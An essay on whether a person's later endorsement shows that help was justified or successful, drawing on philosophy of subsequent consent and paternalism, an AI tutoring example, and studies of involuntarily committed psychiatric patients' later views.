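# Later endorsement as the test of whether help succeeded

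## Two verdicts on the same help

People often change their minds about help. A teenager resents piano lessons and is thankful for them at thirty. A borrower welcomes an easy loan and later wishes the bank had turned him down. On one view, help was justified or successful if the person who received it later comes to approve of it, whatever they thought at the time. According to *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin first suggested something like this in 1972, when he described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see their wisdom. The psychiatrist Alan Stone made a similar expectation, that patients would later be thankful, part of a rationale for treating them against their will. Developers of AI assistants now face the same problem when they decide what counts as having helped.

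In a hypothetical case, a student has a statistics assignment due in the morning and asks an AI assistant to write it for her. If the assistant writes it, she is delighted. If it instead coaches her through the problems one at a time, asking her to choose a test and explain the choice without giving her finished answers, the work takes three hours and she is annoyed.

Some months later, she takes the exam. If the assistant wrote the assignment for her, she cannot do the problems, fails, and regrets the written answer. If it coached her, she passes and is thankful. In a third case, the assistant writes every assignment of the term. She came to the course wanting to understand statistics, but by the end she no longer wants that and is content.

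The verdict at the time is the student's judgment of the help while she is receiving it or just after. The later verdict is her judgment of the same help once its consequences have unfolded. Her later self is the same student at that later date, with whatever beliefs and values she then has. When she fails after the written answer, or passes after the coaching, her later verdict reverses the earlier one. After a term of written answers the two verdicts agree, but this is only partly reassuring, since the help itself may have produced the agreement.

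### What a later verdict can express

"She was thankful in the end" can report several different attitudes. Satisfaction is the least demanding, since she can be content with how things are without comparing them with anything. Gladness requires a comparison. In *Transforming Others*, the philosopher Dana Howard (2015) defines being glad of something as preferring that things turned out as they did rather than some other way, with or without any warm feeling. Regret is the opposite preference. The student who stopped caring about statistics is satisfied, but whether she is glad depends on what she would say if asked to compare her term with a term of coaching, which she may never have thought about.

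Endorsement concerns the decision as well as its result. To endorse help is to judge that the helper's decision was justified. Howard gives the example of a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy with the money without thinking the parent was right to gamble it. Suppose, similarly, that the exam repeats one of the assignment's problems almost word for word, the student remembers the answer the assistant wrote, and she passes. She is glad it wrote the assignment, but she may still think this was a poor way to help someone with an exam coming. Or suppose she accepts the coaching, hands in weaker work than the assistant would have produced, then catches flu and fails the exam. She might judge that coaching her was the right decision and still wish she had the marks.

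Philosophers distinguish being grateful *to* someone for what she did from being grateful *that* something happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* reports an emerging consensus that the second is more or less gladness. Most philosophers also hold that gratitude proper requires a benefactor who is an agent and acted intentionally, so it is uncertain whether the student can owe any to a piece of software. One example in the literature is a prospector who says he is grateful to the mountain where he found gold. The philosopher Tony Manela replies that the man may simply be glad he found it. Perhaps the student's thanks likewise express gladness, and possibly endorsement, rather than gratitude proper.

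Gratitude would be an odd measure of success anyway. Most philosophers accept that a real attempt to help can deserve gratitude even if it fails. If a friend had stayed up until two coaching the student, the student would have reason to thank the friend however the exam went. Help can also succeed without deserving gratitude. John Simmons argues that people owe no gratitude for a benefit they did not want, unless they would have wanted it if not for an impairment such as drunkenness or ignorance. On his view, if the student did not want the coaching, she would owe no thanks for it even if it did her a great deal of good, unless her ignorance of what the exam would demand counts as an impairment.

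A person can consent to something without liking it. Chwang ties consent to not minding, so that a person who consents to what someone did gives up her claim to complain about it or seek compensation. She can consent to dinner at a friend's favorite restaurant while wanting to eat at her own. She can also be glad of an act and refuse to consent to it. In one of Chwang's examples, a prankster throws a bag into a river, and neither he nor the owner knew at the time that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. The owner is glad the bag went in and can fairly demand payment for what the water ruined. The student who passed might likewise be glad of her coaching on the whole and still think that a service she pays for should have done what she asked, or told her at the start that it would not.

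Philosophers dispute whether anyone can consent to something after it is over. Partly for that reason, Howard instead treats endorsement as the attitude that might justify a decision made on someone else's behalf. Endorsement is also a better candidate than gladness, since a person can be glad of a lucky result, which is little evidence of whether the helper chose well.

### When help overrides a request

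*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on values she thinks people share across cultures. One of them is "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic." It is hard to say whether the coaching meets that standard, because the assistant looks out for the student by declining to do what she asked.

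In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin defines an act or omission as paternalistic when it meets three conditions: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the helper does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. The coached student's case easily meets the second condition and may meet the third. It is doubtful that the coaching interferes with her liberty or autonomy, because she can still write the assignment herself, copy a friend's, or open a different assistant.

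Several philosophers have given up the idea that paternalism must restrict liberty, and an example very close to the student's shows why. *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* (Hausman, 2018) describes Martha, who refuses to help a fellow student, Mary, with a math problem because she believes it is better for Mary to work it out alone. Martha has acted paternalistically, even though Mary is as free as she was. Hausman adapts the example from Seana Shiffrin, who defines a paternalistic act as one that aims to affect another person or her legitimate sphere of agency, substitutes the helper's judgment or agency for hers, concerns her own interests or matters properly under her control, and is done on the ground that the helper's judgment or agency is in some respect superior. Hausman thinks most of this is unnecessary. His shorter definition, written for government policy, counts a policy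 as paternalistic if it aims, for the person's benefit, to replace a decision that is properly hers with the policy-maker's view of what she should do.

The shorter definition suits software better, because an assistant probably doesn't regard its judgment as superior to anyone's. But a developer who concludes that coaching is better for students can train an assistant to coach, and the developer is then the one overriding the request.

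Someone might reply that the student has no right to a finished assignment, so withholding one takes nothing from her. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, considers the same reply in a case about a car. Fatima's doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing if she goes to loud concerts. Her friend Rob hides his car keys so that she can't take his car to one. Many people would call this paternalistic even though the car is his. Groll's explanation is that a competent adult is sovereign over her own good, and that others need her authorization to act solely or overridingly for its sake.

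That authorization can be implicit. A professor may require students to hand in drafts they would rather not write. Groll does not count this as paternalism, because the professor's relationship with the students includes permission to structure the class partly for their good. A student who opens a tutoring program has arguably given the same permission. The student in the invented case instead asked a general assistant for a finished piece of work.

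The reason for refusing also matters. Hausman observes that Martha's refusal also saves her trouble, and he suggests that a policy is paternalistic only if its makers would have carried it out without any non-paternalistic reason. If a developer has its assistant decline to help with graded coursework to be fair to other students, and would not do so otherwise, the student is just as annoyed, but the refusal is not paternalistic by this test.

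Coaching the student against her request, for her own good, is therefore mild paternalism. The assistant does it openly, withholds one service on one evening, and she can get around it in a minute. Writing the assignment is not paternalism, however badly things turn out, because an assistant that does what a competent adult asks doesn't override her choice. Hausman criticizes the economist Richard Thaler for defining paternalism so broadly that it includes giving a stranger accurate directions to the subway when she asks for them, which makes it hard to see why anyone would have qualms about paternalism. If the written answer harmed the student, the complaint must be about something else, perhaps carelessness.

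Whether coaching overrides only the student's choice of means or also her ends depends on what she wants. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalists, who would interfere only with means likely to defeat a person's own ends, from strong paternalists, who would also interfere with ends they thought mistaken or irrational. At the start of term the student wants to understand statistics, and coaching corrects a poor choice of means. By the end of term, written answers have led her to stop wanting to understand it. The same coaching would now impose a goal she has given up, and only a strong paternalist could defend it.

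### Permission, benefit and training

People may use the student's later verdict to decide whether the assistant's treatment of her was permissible, whether the help benefited her, or which signal developers should use to train or evaluate an assistant. The remark "She thanked them for it later" tends to obscure the differences between these three questions.

According to Howard, a helper who predicts that someone will be glad can conclude, at most, that the act is a permissible way to treat *that person*. A surprise party may delight John but spoil the birthday dinner his husband Paul had planned. The student's endorsement of an assignment written for her has the same limit, because her classmates and her university also have a stake in whose work she hands in, and she cannot waive their complaints.

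Whether help was permissible is also a separate question from whether it did any good. Howard points out that parents may reasonably make choices that are good for a child but not the best available, since they also have careers, friendships and civic duties. A helper can likewise act permissibly and do little good. On one view of the case, it was permissible to write the assignment for an adult who asked for it, even though this left her worse prepared for the exam. Help can also do good without being permissible. Suppose the assistant had falsely told her that it couldn't write assignments, so that she would have to learn the material, and she then passed the exam. The lie would have benefited her, but lying is one of Dworkin's clear cases of interference with a person's liberty or autonomy.

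Choosing a training signal is a different problem because it concerns a policy for very many users. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and the result depends on when they rate them. If the student rated the help at the time, she would reward the model for writing her assignment, which delighted her, and penalize it for coaching, which annoyed her. Her later ratings would do the opposite in the endings where she fails after the model writes the assignment and passes after it coaches her. The contented student would reward the written answers both at the time and later.

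A training signal has to pick out the assistants that actually help across all those users, but it does not have to justify anything. It has to be affordable and arrive before the model is obsolete, and it should be hard for a model to raise without helping anyone. Exam results might do well on these criteria, although nobody thinks a good mark makes it permissible to have deceived a student. The student's own verdict might have great authority over her case but be nearly useless for training if it arrives a year late and only a few users report theirs.

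The view that the later verdict decides therefore combines three claims, and a person could accept one and reject the others. The claim about permission is that a way of helping someone was permissible if she later endorses the decision, or if the helper had good reason to expect that she would. The claim about benefit is that the help succeeded if she is later glad of it. The claim about training is that developers should train and evaluate assistants on users' later verdicts when these differ from their verdicts at the time.

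## Consent given after the fact

Philosophers first made the claim about permission when they were discussing children. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin asks what entitles parents to interfere with a child's liberty. He argues that children lack some of the capacities needed for fully rational decisions, such as the ability to put off a pleasure for long, while the dangers they face are real and sometimes permanent. Parents therefore have a duty to restrict them. But Dworkin thinks this power has an important limit, which is that parents are wagering on the child later recognizing that the restrictions were wise. He calls this later recognition "future-oriented consent", meaning what the child will come to welcome as opposed to what he welcomes now.

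This wording leaves the role of later recognition unclear. Suppose a grown child comes to see that an early bedtime was wise. Since people can only recognize wisdom that is already there, perhaps the bedtime's wisdom justified it all along, and her agreement is just good evidence of this. Or her agreement may itself make the bedtime permissible. Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, attributes this stronger view to Dworkin, on which a restriction is justified if and only if the child later comes to appreciate it.

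For adults, Dworkin looks to agreements made beforehand, as when Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast, and to restrictions that fully rational people would accept as insurance against their own weaknesses. He does not simply extend the idea of later consent to adults. He warns against philosophers who argue that many adults reason as badly as children, so that anyone who coerces them is only doing what they would do if fully rational, and isn't really opposing their will. He would rather admit that this is interference.

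Dworkin mentions an adult's later judgment once, in the example of a driver who leaves his seat belt off because he gives enormous weight to the bother of fastening it. Dworkin suggests that calling this a mistake partly means predicting that, after a serious accident, the driver would admit the bother had been slight. But he notes that predicting what will happen to someone is different from predicting how that person will evaluate it, and that people are more reluctant to let others overrule their values than their factual beliefs.

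### Carter's theory

In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) remarks that Dworkin did not follow up his own lead, and builds a general theory on consent. She defines an act as paternalistic if it coercively interferes with someone, or attempts to, primarily to protect or promote that person's welfare. Such acts need justifying because they appear to violate a right to non-interference. Carter claims that a condition founded on actual consent is both necessary and sufficient to justify them.

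Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes Carter's condition in order to criticize it. The condition requires that the person either explicitly consents before the interference, or afterwards explicitly consents or is disposed to consent when asked or given relevant information. The disposition matters because people often leave without saying anything. Suppose a lifeguard drags a swimmer out of calm-looking water, and the swimmer swears at him and goes home. If the swimmer would have consented on hearing about the rip current, the condition is met, even though nobody told him and he never consented.

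Not all consent counts. In her master's thesis on the same subject, Carter (1974), in *A justification of paternalism*, excludes consent that someone gains by "warping" a person's preferences, and consent that is due to missing information or a logical error. Laid out as premises, the argument for later consent runs roughly like this:

1. A person has a right that others not coerce her for her own good.
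2. She can waive this right, and if she does, a coercive act that it would otherwise forbid does not wrong her.
3. She can waive it by consenting before the act. She can equally waive it by consenting afterwards, or by being disposed afterwards to consent on request or on receiving relevant information.
4. Her consent does not count if someone obtained it by warping her preferences, or if she gives it only because she lacks relevant information or has made a logical error.
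5. If the act does not wrong her, and nothing else counts against it, such as harm to other people, it is justified.
6. Therefore, if nothing else counts against it, a coercive act for her own good is justified when she later gives consent that counts, or is disposed to give it.

Carter also holds that only consent can justify an act, so an act is unjustified if the person neither consents nor is disposed to consent to it.

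The clause about dispositions is a little awkward for a theory based on actual consent. The swimmer's disposition is a real fact about him, but consent he never gives looks a lot like hypothetical consent, which is what someone would agree to under conditions that may never hold. Chwang counts hypothetical consent among the less reputable ways to justify interference, and later consent appeals to him partly because it could make hypothetical consent unnecessary.

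Almost everyone accepts that a person can waive a right by consenting beforehand. The dispute is over whether she can also do so afterwards. Chwang defends later consent by arguing that each objection to it applies equally to prior consent. Since nobody rejects prior consent because of these objections, he concludes that nobody should reject later consent because of them either. His position is more modest than Carter's, since he argues only that later consent can sometimes make an act permissible. One use he has in mind is clinical research in emergencies, when researchers may have no chance to ask the patient first.

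### Why thanks are not consent

In a 1986 book, Van De Veer imagines that a gang of hoodlums knocks out a traveller, which keeps him from boarding a plane. The plane explodes and kills everyone on it. The traveller is grateful that they stopped him, but his gratitude hardly makes the assault permissible.

Chwang agrees about the hoodlums but denies that the case refutes later consent. The traveller wants things to have gone as they did, but like the owner of the bag with the scorpion in it, he can still think the act was wrong, refuse to consent to it, and demand compensation. According to Chwang, critics keep attacking the view that gratitude justifies paternalism because they assume that later consent must be a kind of gratitude. In a 1994 article, Tziporah Kasachkoff summarizes Dworkin as having suggested that later gratitude might justify paternalism, although Dworkin never used the word.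 Chwang thinks the defenders are partly to blame, since Dworkin wrote of what a child will "welcome" and Carter tied later consent to approval. A person who welcomes, approves of or is grateful for an act must want it to have happened, but people can consent to things they don't want.

Husak, who rejects the idea of later consent, also distinguishes it from being glad afterward that something happened. Suppose his wife leaves him for another man, and the division of their property depends on whether he consented to the separation. He then marries a woman he loves more and decides that his first wife did him a favor. She could not go back to court and argue that he has now consented to her leaving.

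On Chwang's account, consent involves not minding an act and giving up any claim over it. The person must consider the matter, because having no attitude to an act is different from not minding it. In Chwang's clearest example, which comes from his own experience, a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's article in his dissertation and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind, and told him so. On this account, consent given beforehand expresses the same attitude and differs only in timing.

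This gives very little support to the parent who says "you'll thank me one day." Chwang says he has no view on the moral force of gratitude, and that in the clearest cases of later consent the person does not welcome the act at all. A grown child might be thankful for years of piano lessons and still hold it against her parents that they forced her. Another might get nothing from the lessons but not hold them against her parents. Only the second child consents in Chwang's sense, and she isn't thankful. Later thanks may well be evidence that the help did some good, which bears on the claim about benefit. But if Chwang is right about consent, a person who gives thanks does not thereby waive anything.

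### Waiving a right after the act

Peter Gardner objected in 1983 that the idea of later consent is odd because consenting, like giving permission, concerns the present or the future. Van De Veer argues that someone with a right she can waive keeps it until she waives it. The swimmer therefore still had his right when the lifeguard grabbed him, and Van De Veer finds it "surpassingly mysterious" how anything the swimmer does later could remove that right. Van De Veer wonders whether the theory requires causation backwards in time.

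Chwang answers that not minding something after it has happened isn't mysterious. He also compares the case to a loan. A borrower can get a loan today because he will repay it later, and nobody finds that puzzling.

The reply deals with the worry about backward causation, because later events can settle how to describe earlier ones without causing them. A remark on Tuesday can be the last thing a man said to his brother because of an accident on Wednesday. Similarly, an act might count as consented to because of what its subject says next week. The loan is a weaker comparison, because a borrower who defaults still got the loan.

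But Chwang's argument requires that later consent, like earlier consent, prevent a wrong from occurring. If a homeowner tells her neighbor on Monday that he may take her ladder, he owes her nothing when he takes it on Tuesday. If he takes it without asking and she finds out and doesn't mind, she seems to have had a complaint and let it go. Giving up a claim to compensation usually implies that there was a claim, as when a creditor forgives a debt.

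Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, recounts an example from Kasachkoff. If someone steals my property and I later approve, the act is still theft, not borrowing. Gunderson adds that consent has to come first because a right protects its holder by making certain acts wrong unless she permits them. This would be little protection if everyone had to wait to see whether she permitted them later. Like Kasachkoff and others, he concludes that apparent consent after the fact is more like forgiveness or approval.

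Chwang himself wonders whether forgiveness is the right word. He is inclined to think nobody can forgive a brother's betrayal while suing him for it, though he admits the intuition isn't strong. The two sides therefore largely agree about the attitude but disagree about its effect. The graduate student's case doesn't settle that disagreement. The citation may have been permissible because Chwang turned out not to mind, or it may have been slightly presumptuous and Chwang let it pass. The second description seems more natural, at least to anyone who thinks the student should have asked first. Chwang has shown that later consent is coherent, but not that it makes an act permissible, as Carter's argument requires.

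### Luck and reasonable expectations

Van De Veer also objects that later consent makes morality depend on luck. A helper may coerce someone in the reasonable belief that she will consent later, but lightning or a car may kill her before she does. In Husak's version, four-year-old Billy would skip his vegetables and eat only ice cream, so his father withholds the ice cream until he has eaten the vegetables. If a bus kills Billy before he is old enough to have an opinion about this, his father was surely still justified.

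Chwang replies that the objection mixes two standards for judging an act, its actual results and the results the person acting could reasonably expect. Suppose someone saves a drowning child who grows up to be the next Hitler, which nobody could have foreseen. A utilitarian who judges by actual results will call the rescue wrong, though perhaps not blameworthy, while one who judges by what the rescuer could reasonably expect will call it right.

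If acts are judged by what actually happened, luck can undermine prior consent too. Chwang imagines a patient who refuses surgery, and malicious meddlers who convince the surgeon that she agreed. The surgeon then operates without consent, through no fault of his own. If acts are judged by what people could reasonably expect, the surgeon is cleared, but so is a helper who had good reason to expect consent that an accident prevented. Chwang concludes that critics cannot judge later consent by what happened and prior consent by what people could reasonably expect.

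This is a good answer to the complaint about luck, but the two cases differ somewhat. The surgeon is wrong about an existing fact, which he could in principle discover by speaking to the patient alone, whereas Billy's father cannot check what Billy will think at thirty. Chwang concedes that later consent may always be less certain in practice, and says that in many cases the helper will therefore not be confident enough of it to justify acting.

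The expectation standard also answers another of Husak's objections, that a father deciding what to do at dinner can't use a theory if he would have to wait decades for its answer. Under this standard, he can act on a forecast. But Chwang accepts that, strictly speaking, consent then conveys no authority, whether it comes before or after the act. The authority comes entirely from the helper's justified expectation of consent. The later verdict therefore doesn't decide whether help was permissible. A helper with good grounds for expecting consent acted permissibly even if the person never gives it, and consent that nobody could have foreseen doesn't justify what a reckless helper did.

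Husak thinks even a perfect forecast would be irrelevant. Billy might fail to appreciate the restriction because he grows up to be stubborn or stupid. He might also change his mind several times, and then it is unclear which opinion counts. Carter could discount some of this, since her theory allows for missing information and logical errors, but a stubborn man may have neither problem. Even if the father foresaw that Billy would resent the vegetables out of stubbornness, he should presumably serve them. This is strong evidence against Carter's claim that consent is necessary, at least for small children.

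Husak asks whether the interference is reasonable instead of relying on consent. Billy's case is fairly clear because his father interferes very little, health is obviously valuable, the method will probably work, a four-year-old is in a poor position to decide, and a parent is the right person to step in. None of these reasons depends on what Billy will say later.

### Nostalgia

Gardner points out that adults look back on their schooldays too favourably. They forget what was unpleasant, or they remember it but dismiss it because they think children's suffering matters little. Either habit makes them more likely to consent to what adults once did to them.

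Chwang answers that people also view the future too favourably. A person may agree to something without considering how badly it could go, and may discount future pain just as others discount past pain. In his view, these errors discredit uninformed consent, whether someone gives it before or after the fact. Carter's theory already excludes such consent, because a man who has forgotten how miserable he was at school lacks relevant information.

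This works as a defense of later consent in principle. Chwang also says that there is no reason to think the errors are more common in retrospect, and that even if they were, this would only be a reason to set aside the cases they affect. But how often the errors occur matters a great deal to a helper who must decide what to do. Errors may also be harder to correct in retrospect. A doctor can correct a patient's wishful thinking before an operation by going through the risks, but forty years after a bad school, there may be nobody who can restore what a former pupil has forgotten.

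### Refusal at the time

The most serious objection concerns a character Chwang calls Don Juan. He has sex with women who refuse, because he believes, with good reason, that they will change their attitude afterwards. If later consent makes acts permissible, it seems to make his acts permissible, even though they are rape whatever the women later say.

Chwang first responds that readers probably imagine the women welcoming the encounter afterwards, which is not consent in his sense. If they neither welcome nor mind it, he writes, then "arguably Don Juan was permitted after all." This is very hard to accept. Each woman refused and Don Juan ignored her, and it isn't clear why her not minding later should make that permissible. Someone who already doubted that not minding can justify an act after the fact will take this case as confirmation.

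His second response is better. Suppose a woman consents to sex in advance but refuses when the time comes. It is still rape if Don Juan continues, yet nobody concludes that prior consent is always worthless. Chwang infers that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal at the time usually outweighs consent given at any other time. He contrasts this with an agreement to sell a collection of Beatles albums for $50 the next day, where the seller's change of heart deserves less protection.

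But refusals also seem to outweigh consent given at other times in cases that have nothing to do with sex. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty describes Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and asked a friend to pierce his ear. On the day, he loses his nerve and says no, as he always does at such moments. He always regains it later, so the friend knows he will say afterwards that the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce his ear. In another case, Bethany offers to let someone cut across her lawn, but withdraws the offer because she wrongly believes he took her garden gnome. He can prove who the real thief is, and knows she will later say he could have crossed. He still may not cross while she refuses.

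Bethany's case is particularly awkward for Carter because she is disposed to consent on receiving a relevant piece of information, as the third premise requires. The walker would be crossing for his own convenience rather than her good, so this isn't paternalism. But the premise is about how people waive rights, and it seems to give the wrong result here.

Dougherty's principle is that, outside binding contracts, a refusal made in a fit state of mind matters morally even if the person has consented before or will consent later. Chwang's album example is not an exception, since he supposes that the buyer and seller may have signed a contract. Combined with this principle, Chwang's strategy undermines the use Carter wanted to make of it. If Chwang is right that later consent has the same standing as prior consent, then later consent must also give way when a person in a fit state of mind refuses.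 People who defend paternalism usually need a justification precisely because the person is refusing.

### The unsafe bridge

Later consent should be most plausible as a justification for interfering when the person has had no chance to refuse, as in Chwang's favorite example. It comes from *On Liberty*, where John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, anyone may seize him and turn him back.

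Almost everything about this case favors Carter and Chwang. The interference lasts a few seconds. The man will very probably say that he doesn't mind, and he will say so because he has learned about the bridge and thought about it, whereas brainwashed consent bypasses a person's reason. Chwang holds that expected later consent explains well why seizing him is permissible.

The philosopher C. L. Ten agrees that people in such situations usually come to appreciate the interference, but he denies that their consent is necessary. In The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, he supposes that the man condemns his rescuers. It would then be wrong to interfere with him again, but the first interference remains justified, so long as nobody knew at the time that he would not consent. The man's ignorance of the danger might explain why the first interference is justified just as well as his later consent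 does. Mill himself argued that turning the man back does not really infringe his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river.

Ten's qualification still gives the forecast some role. If the rescuers know that this man will object, they may have to let him go. But they could know this only from something true of him now, for instance that he takes such risks deliberately, or would rather die than have strangers lay hands on him. The forecast would then matter as evidence of what he already wants. People often use "he won't mind" in this way. Dougherty allows that a friend may borrow a pen left lying around while its owner is away. The friend's guess about how the owner will react is also a guess about what he would say if he were in the room.

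Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, takes a harsher view of attempts to find consent where the law overrides a competent person's choice. He argues that these attempts tend to be either incoherent or morally weak, and that the few successful ones rely on the good that the restriction does. He wants policymakers to weigh that good openly against the lost liberty. The bridge example gives his view some support. If the bridge were sound, few people would think a stranger could grab the man merely because he is easygoing and won't mind. Expected consent therefore seems to need support from the benefit, whereas no benefit would be necessary if the man had said beforehand that anyone could grab him whenever they liked.

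The case for relying on later consent is much weaker for the student with the statistics assignment than for the man on the bridge. She has said what she wants, and the exam is months away. If an assistant expects that giving her written answers will leave her unprepared, it has time to tell her so and let her respond.

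## The thank-you theory and what committed patients say afterwards

A man in an acute psychosis may refuse medication because he believes the nurses are poisoning him. Dougherty's principle protects refusals people make in a fit state of mind, so it doesn't settle what a doctor may do about this one. In 1975 Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard, defended detaining and treating some such patients because he expected them to be grateful once they recovered. He called this the "thank you theory" of civil commitment, the legal process for holding someone in a psychiatric hospital without their agreement.

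American law was moving in the opposite direction. States had long committed mentally ill people whom a doctor thought needed treatment. Testa and West (2010) trace the change to a 1964 standard in Washington, D.C., which required that the person also pose an imminent threat to someone's safety or be unable to provide for basic survival. California adopted a similar law five years later, and most other states followed. In 1972 a federal court ruled that Wisconsin could commit people only if it proved, beyond a reasonable doubt, an extreme likelihood of immediate harm. Stone (1981) complained in *Developments in Law and Psychiatry* that this approach neglected the needs of psychotic patients, most of whom are not dangerous.

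Two reviewers of Stone's 1975 monograph, *Mental Health and Law*, describe his proposal differently. According to Peele (1976), the test is whether the patient, after recovering his rationality, would say "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against ..." Robitscher (1978) quotes Stone's own words, in which the test is whether a reasonable man, given the patient's illness and suffering, would give up some freedom in that particular institution in exchange for treatment with the results it usually has in similar cases.

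A reasonable man might accept the exchange while this patient never would, perhaps because the patient cares unusually strongly about his liberty or hates what the drugs do to him. A doctor can also apply the reasonable-man test on the day of admission, since it depends only on facts about the illness and the hospital. The test is closer to hypothetical consent than to the later consent that Carter and Chwang defend.

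Stone would allow commitment only if the illness was serious and reliably diagnosed, the patient's refusal was incompetent, and treatment in a decent institution could reasonably be expected. According to Peele, Stone thought that patients would be thankful only if effective treatment was assured, and he hoped that peer review would raise hospitals' standards enough to assure it. Stone wanted to leave dangerous behavior to the criminal law and to commit people only when they stood to benefit.

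A case described by Testa and West shows why the thank-you theory needs these conditions. In 1860 a clergyman had his wife, Elizabeth Packard, committed to an asylum in Illinois for exploring spiritual traditions outside his Presbyterian faith. The asylum diagnosed "moral insanity" and held her for three years. After her release she sued for wrongful confinement, won, and spent the rest of her life campaigning to change the commitment laws. Her husband may well have expected her to thank him, and without the conditions, anyone sure enough of his own judgment could predict the same.

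The thanks themselves probably don't justify anything in Stone's theory. His 1981 chapter gives three reasons for overriding a refusal of treatment. Doing so relieves needless suffering, protects other patients from the patient's disturbed behavior, and sacrifices no freedom of choice when the patient cannot exercise any. All three reasons could hold for a patient who never thanks anyone, and the second is not even paternalistic. Later gratitude looks more like a sign that the doctors applied the conditions correctly.

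The theory therefore predicts only that patients who meet Stone's conditions will mostly approve, after recovering, of having been detained. Ordinary hospitals also hold many patients who don't meet them. *An empirical comparison of the Stone and dangerousness criteria for civil commitment* applied both standards to 503 patients in an emergency setting in Massachusetts. Only 35 were committable under Stone's criteria, and the state could already commit 32 of them. His criteria were stricter than the dangerousness standard, which surprised the researchers. A sample of committed patients probably includes many whom Stone would have released, so finding that few of them are thankful doesn't refute his theory.

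Some states have since moved partway back toward his view. Coleman (2024), in *Holding the Guardrails on Involuntary Commitment*, cites an Alaska law that allows commitment when untreated mental illness will cause severe distress, significantly impair a person's judgment, and substantially reduce her ability to function independently. Utah added a similar provision in 2022.

### Interviews before discharge

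Several early studies asked patients what they thought while they were still in the hospital. In 1983 John Kane and colleagues interviewed 75 involuntary patients after admission. Before discharge, they reinterviewed 35 who had strongly objected to some aspect of their commitment. The question most relevant to the theory was "Should you have been committed?" Patients' answers to it were significantly more favorable in the second interview.

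Kane and colleagues warned against reading too much into this, because they had chosen patients who objected strongly. A person who gives an extreme answer on one day tends to give a milder one on another, even if nothing has happened in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and here it would look like growing approval.

Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*, interviewed 104 patients at a state hospital and 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two-thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had initially doubted the value of being there. By discharge, 15 of these patients, roughly four in ten, had come to see the stay as helpful.

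The 15 were younger than the doubters who did not change their minds, had diagnoses of schizophrenia or a mood disorder, and had improved by discharge, according to whoever assessed them. This fits Stone's conditions quite well, since these are serious illnesses for which psychiatrists had treatments. Beck and Golowka concluded that hospitals should consider involuntary treatment only when they can offer high-quality care for a disorder of this general kind. But a patient can call a stay helpful without agreeing that anyone should have forced him into it.

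Patients in the hospital also depend on the people whose decisions they are judging. *Parens Patriae Considerations in the Commitment Process*, by Bursztajn, Gutheil and colleagues, studied a setting where this dependence was easy to see. (*Parens patriae* is the doctrine that the state may act as a parent to people who cannot look after themselves.) Voluntary patients at the Massachusetts Mental Health Center who wanted to leave against medical advice had to give three days' written notice. In that time, the psychiatrist could ask a court to commit them for up to six months. Patients could also withdraw the notice, which might suggest that they had come to agree with the doctors.

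Between 1980 and 1983, clinicians filled in questionnaires about 71 such patients, 56 of whom withdrew their notice. When the clinician sought commitment, or would have if the patient had not withdrawn, 40 of 45 patients withdrew. When the clinician was willing to let the patient go, 16 of 26 withdrew.

The sicker patients may have recognized that they needed to stay, since clinicians rated those who withdrew as more in need of treatment, on average. But clinicians also usually told patients what they were likely to do, and a patient who expects to be held anyway has good reason to stay voluntarily and avoid the court. Bursztajn and colleagues describe the change of mind as "perhaps grateful, perhaps compliant". The questionnaires went only to clinicians, so they cannot show whether patients were grateful or compliant.

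### A month after discharge

William Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, avoided much of this problem by waiting until patients had gone home. They interviewed 433 patients, 140 of them involuntary, within two days of admission to two university psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia between 1992 and 1994. They interviewed 270 of them again about a month after discharge. By then, none of the patients was legally required to accept treatment, and the interviewers introduced themselves as researchers and promised confidentiality.

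At admission, the interviewers asked patients whether they believed they needed to be in a hospital. About three-quarters said yes. Of the 64 patients who said no and answered again at follow-up, 33 (52%) said they had needed it. Of the 198 who had said yes, only 9 (5%) later said they had not needed it.

Regression to the mean is less of a worry here because the researchers followed patients who had given either answer. If people were just answering inconsistently, about as many should have moved from no to yes as from yes to no. A split of 33 to 9 is very unlikely to be chance.

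This is fairly good evidence that many patients came to see their need differently. But the 64 included people who had entered the hospital voluntarily despite thinking they didn't need it, and a theory of involuntary treatment has to hold for the patients who were committed. Among committed patients who had denied needing the hospital, 61% still denied it a month after leaving. Patients who had denied the need were also less likely to change their minds if they felt coerced at admission (20 of 45 did, compared with 13 of 18 who did not feel coerced).

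Gardner and colleagues suggest two explanations for the patients who still disapproved of their hospitalization afterwards. Some may have been right, and hospitalizing them may have been a clinical error. Others may have needed treatment but kept objecting because relatives or staff pushed them harder than necessary. If the second explanation is correct, part of the later disapproval is a reaction to how the help was given, and gentler doctors might have earned more thanks from the same patients.

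Whether patients thought they were ill also seems to have mattered. Among those who denied needing the hospital, 25 of the 39 who accepted that they had a mental illness later changed their minds, compared with 8 of the 23 who did not. The severity of the illness at admission made no detectable difference.

The interviewers also asked how much influence, control, choice and freedom patients had had over their admission, and how fairly and seriously people had treated them. These answers hardly changed. Patients reported slightly more coercion and less fairness than before, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also did not report better feelings about having been admitted. Gardner and colleagues concluded that "thank you" is somewhat misleading. They compare these patients to people who have been through an ordeal imposed by others who seemed unjust or insensitive.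 Such people may believe the ordeal made them stronger without being grateful to those who imposed it.

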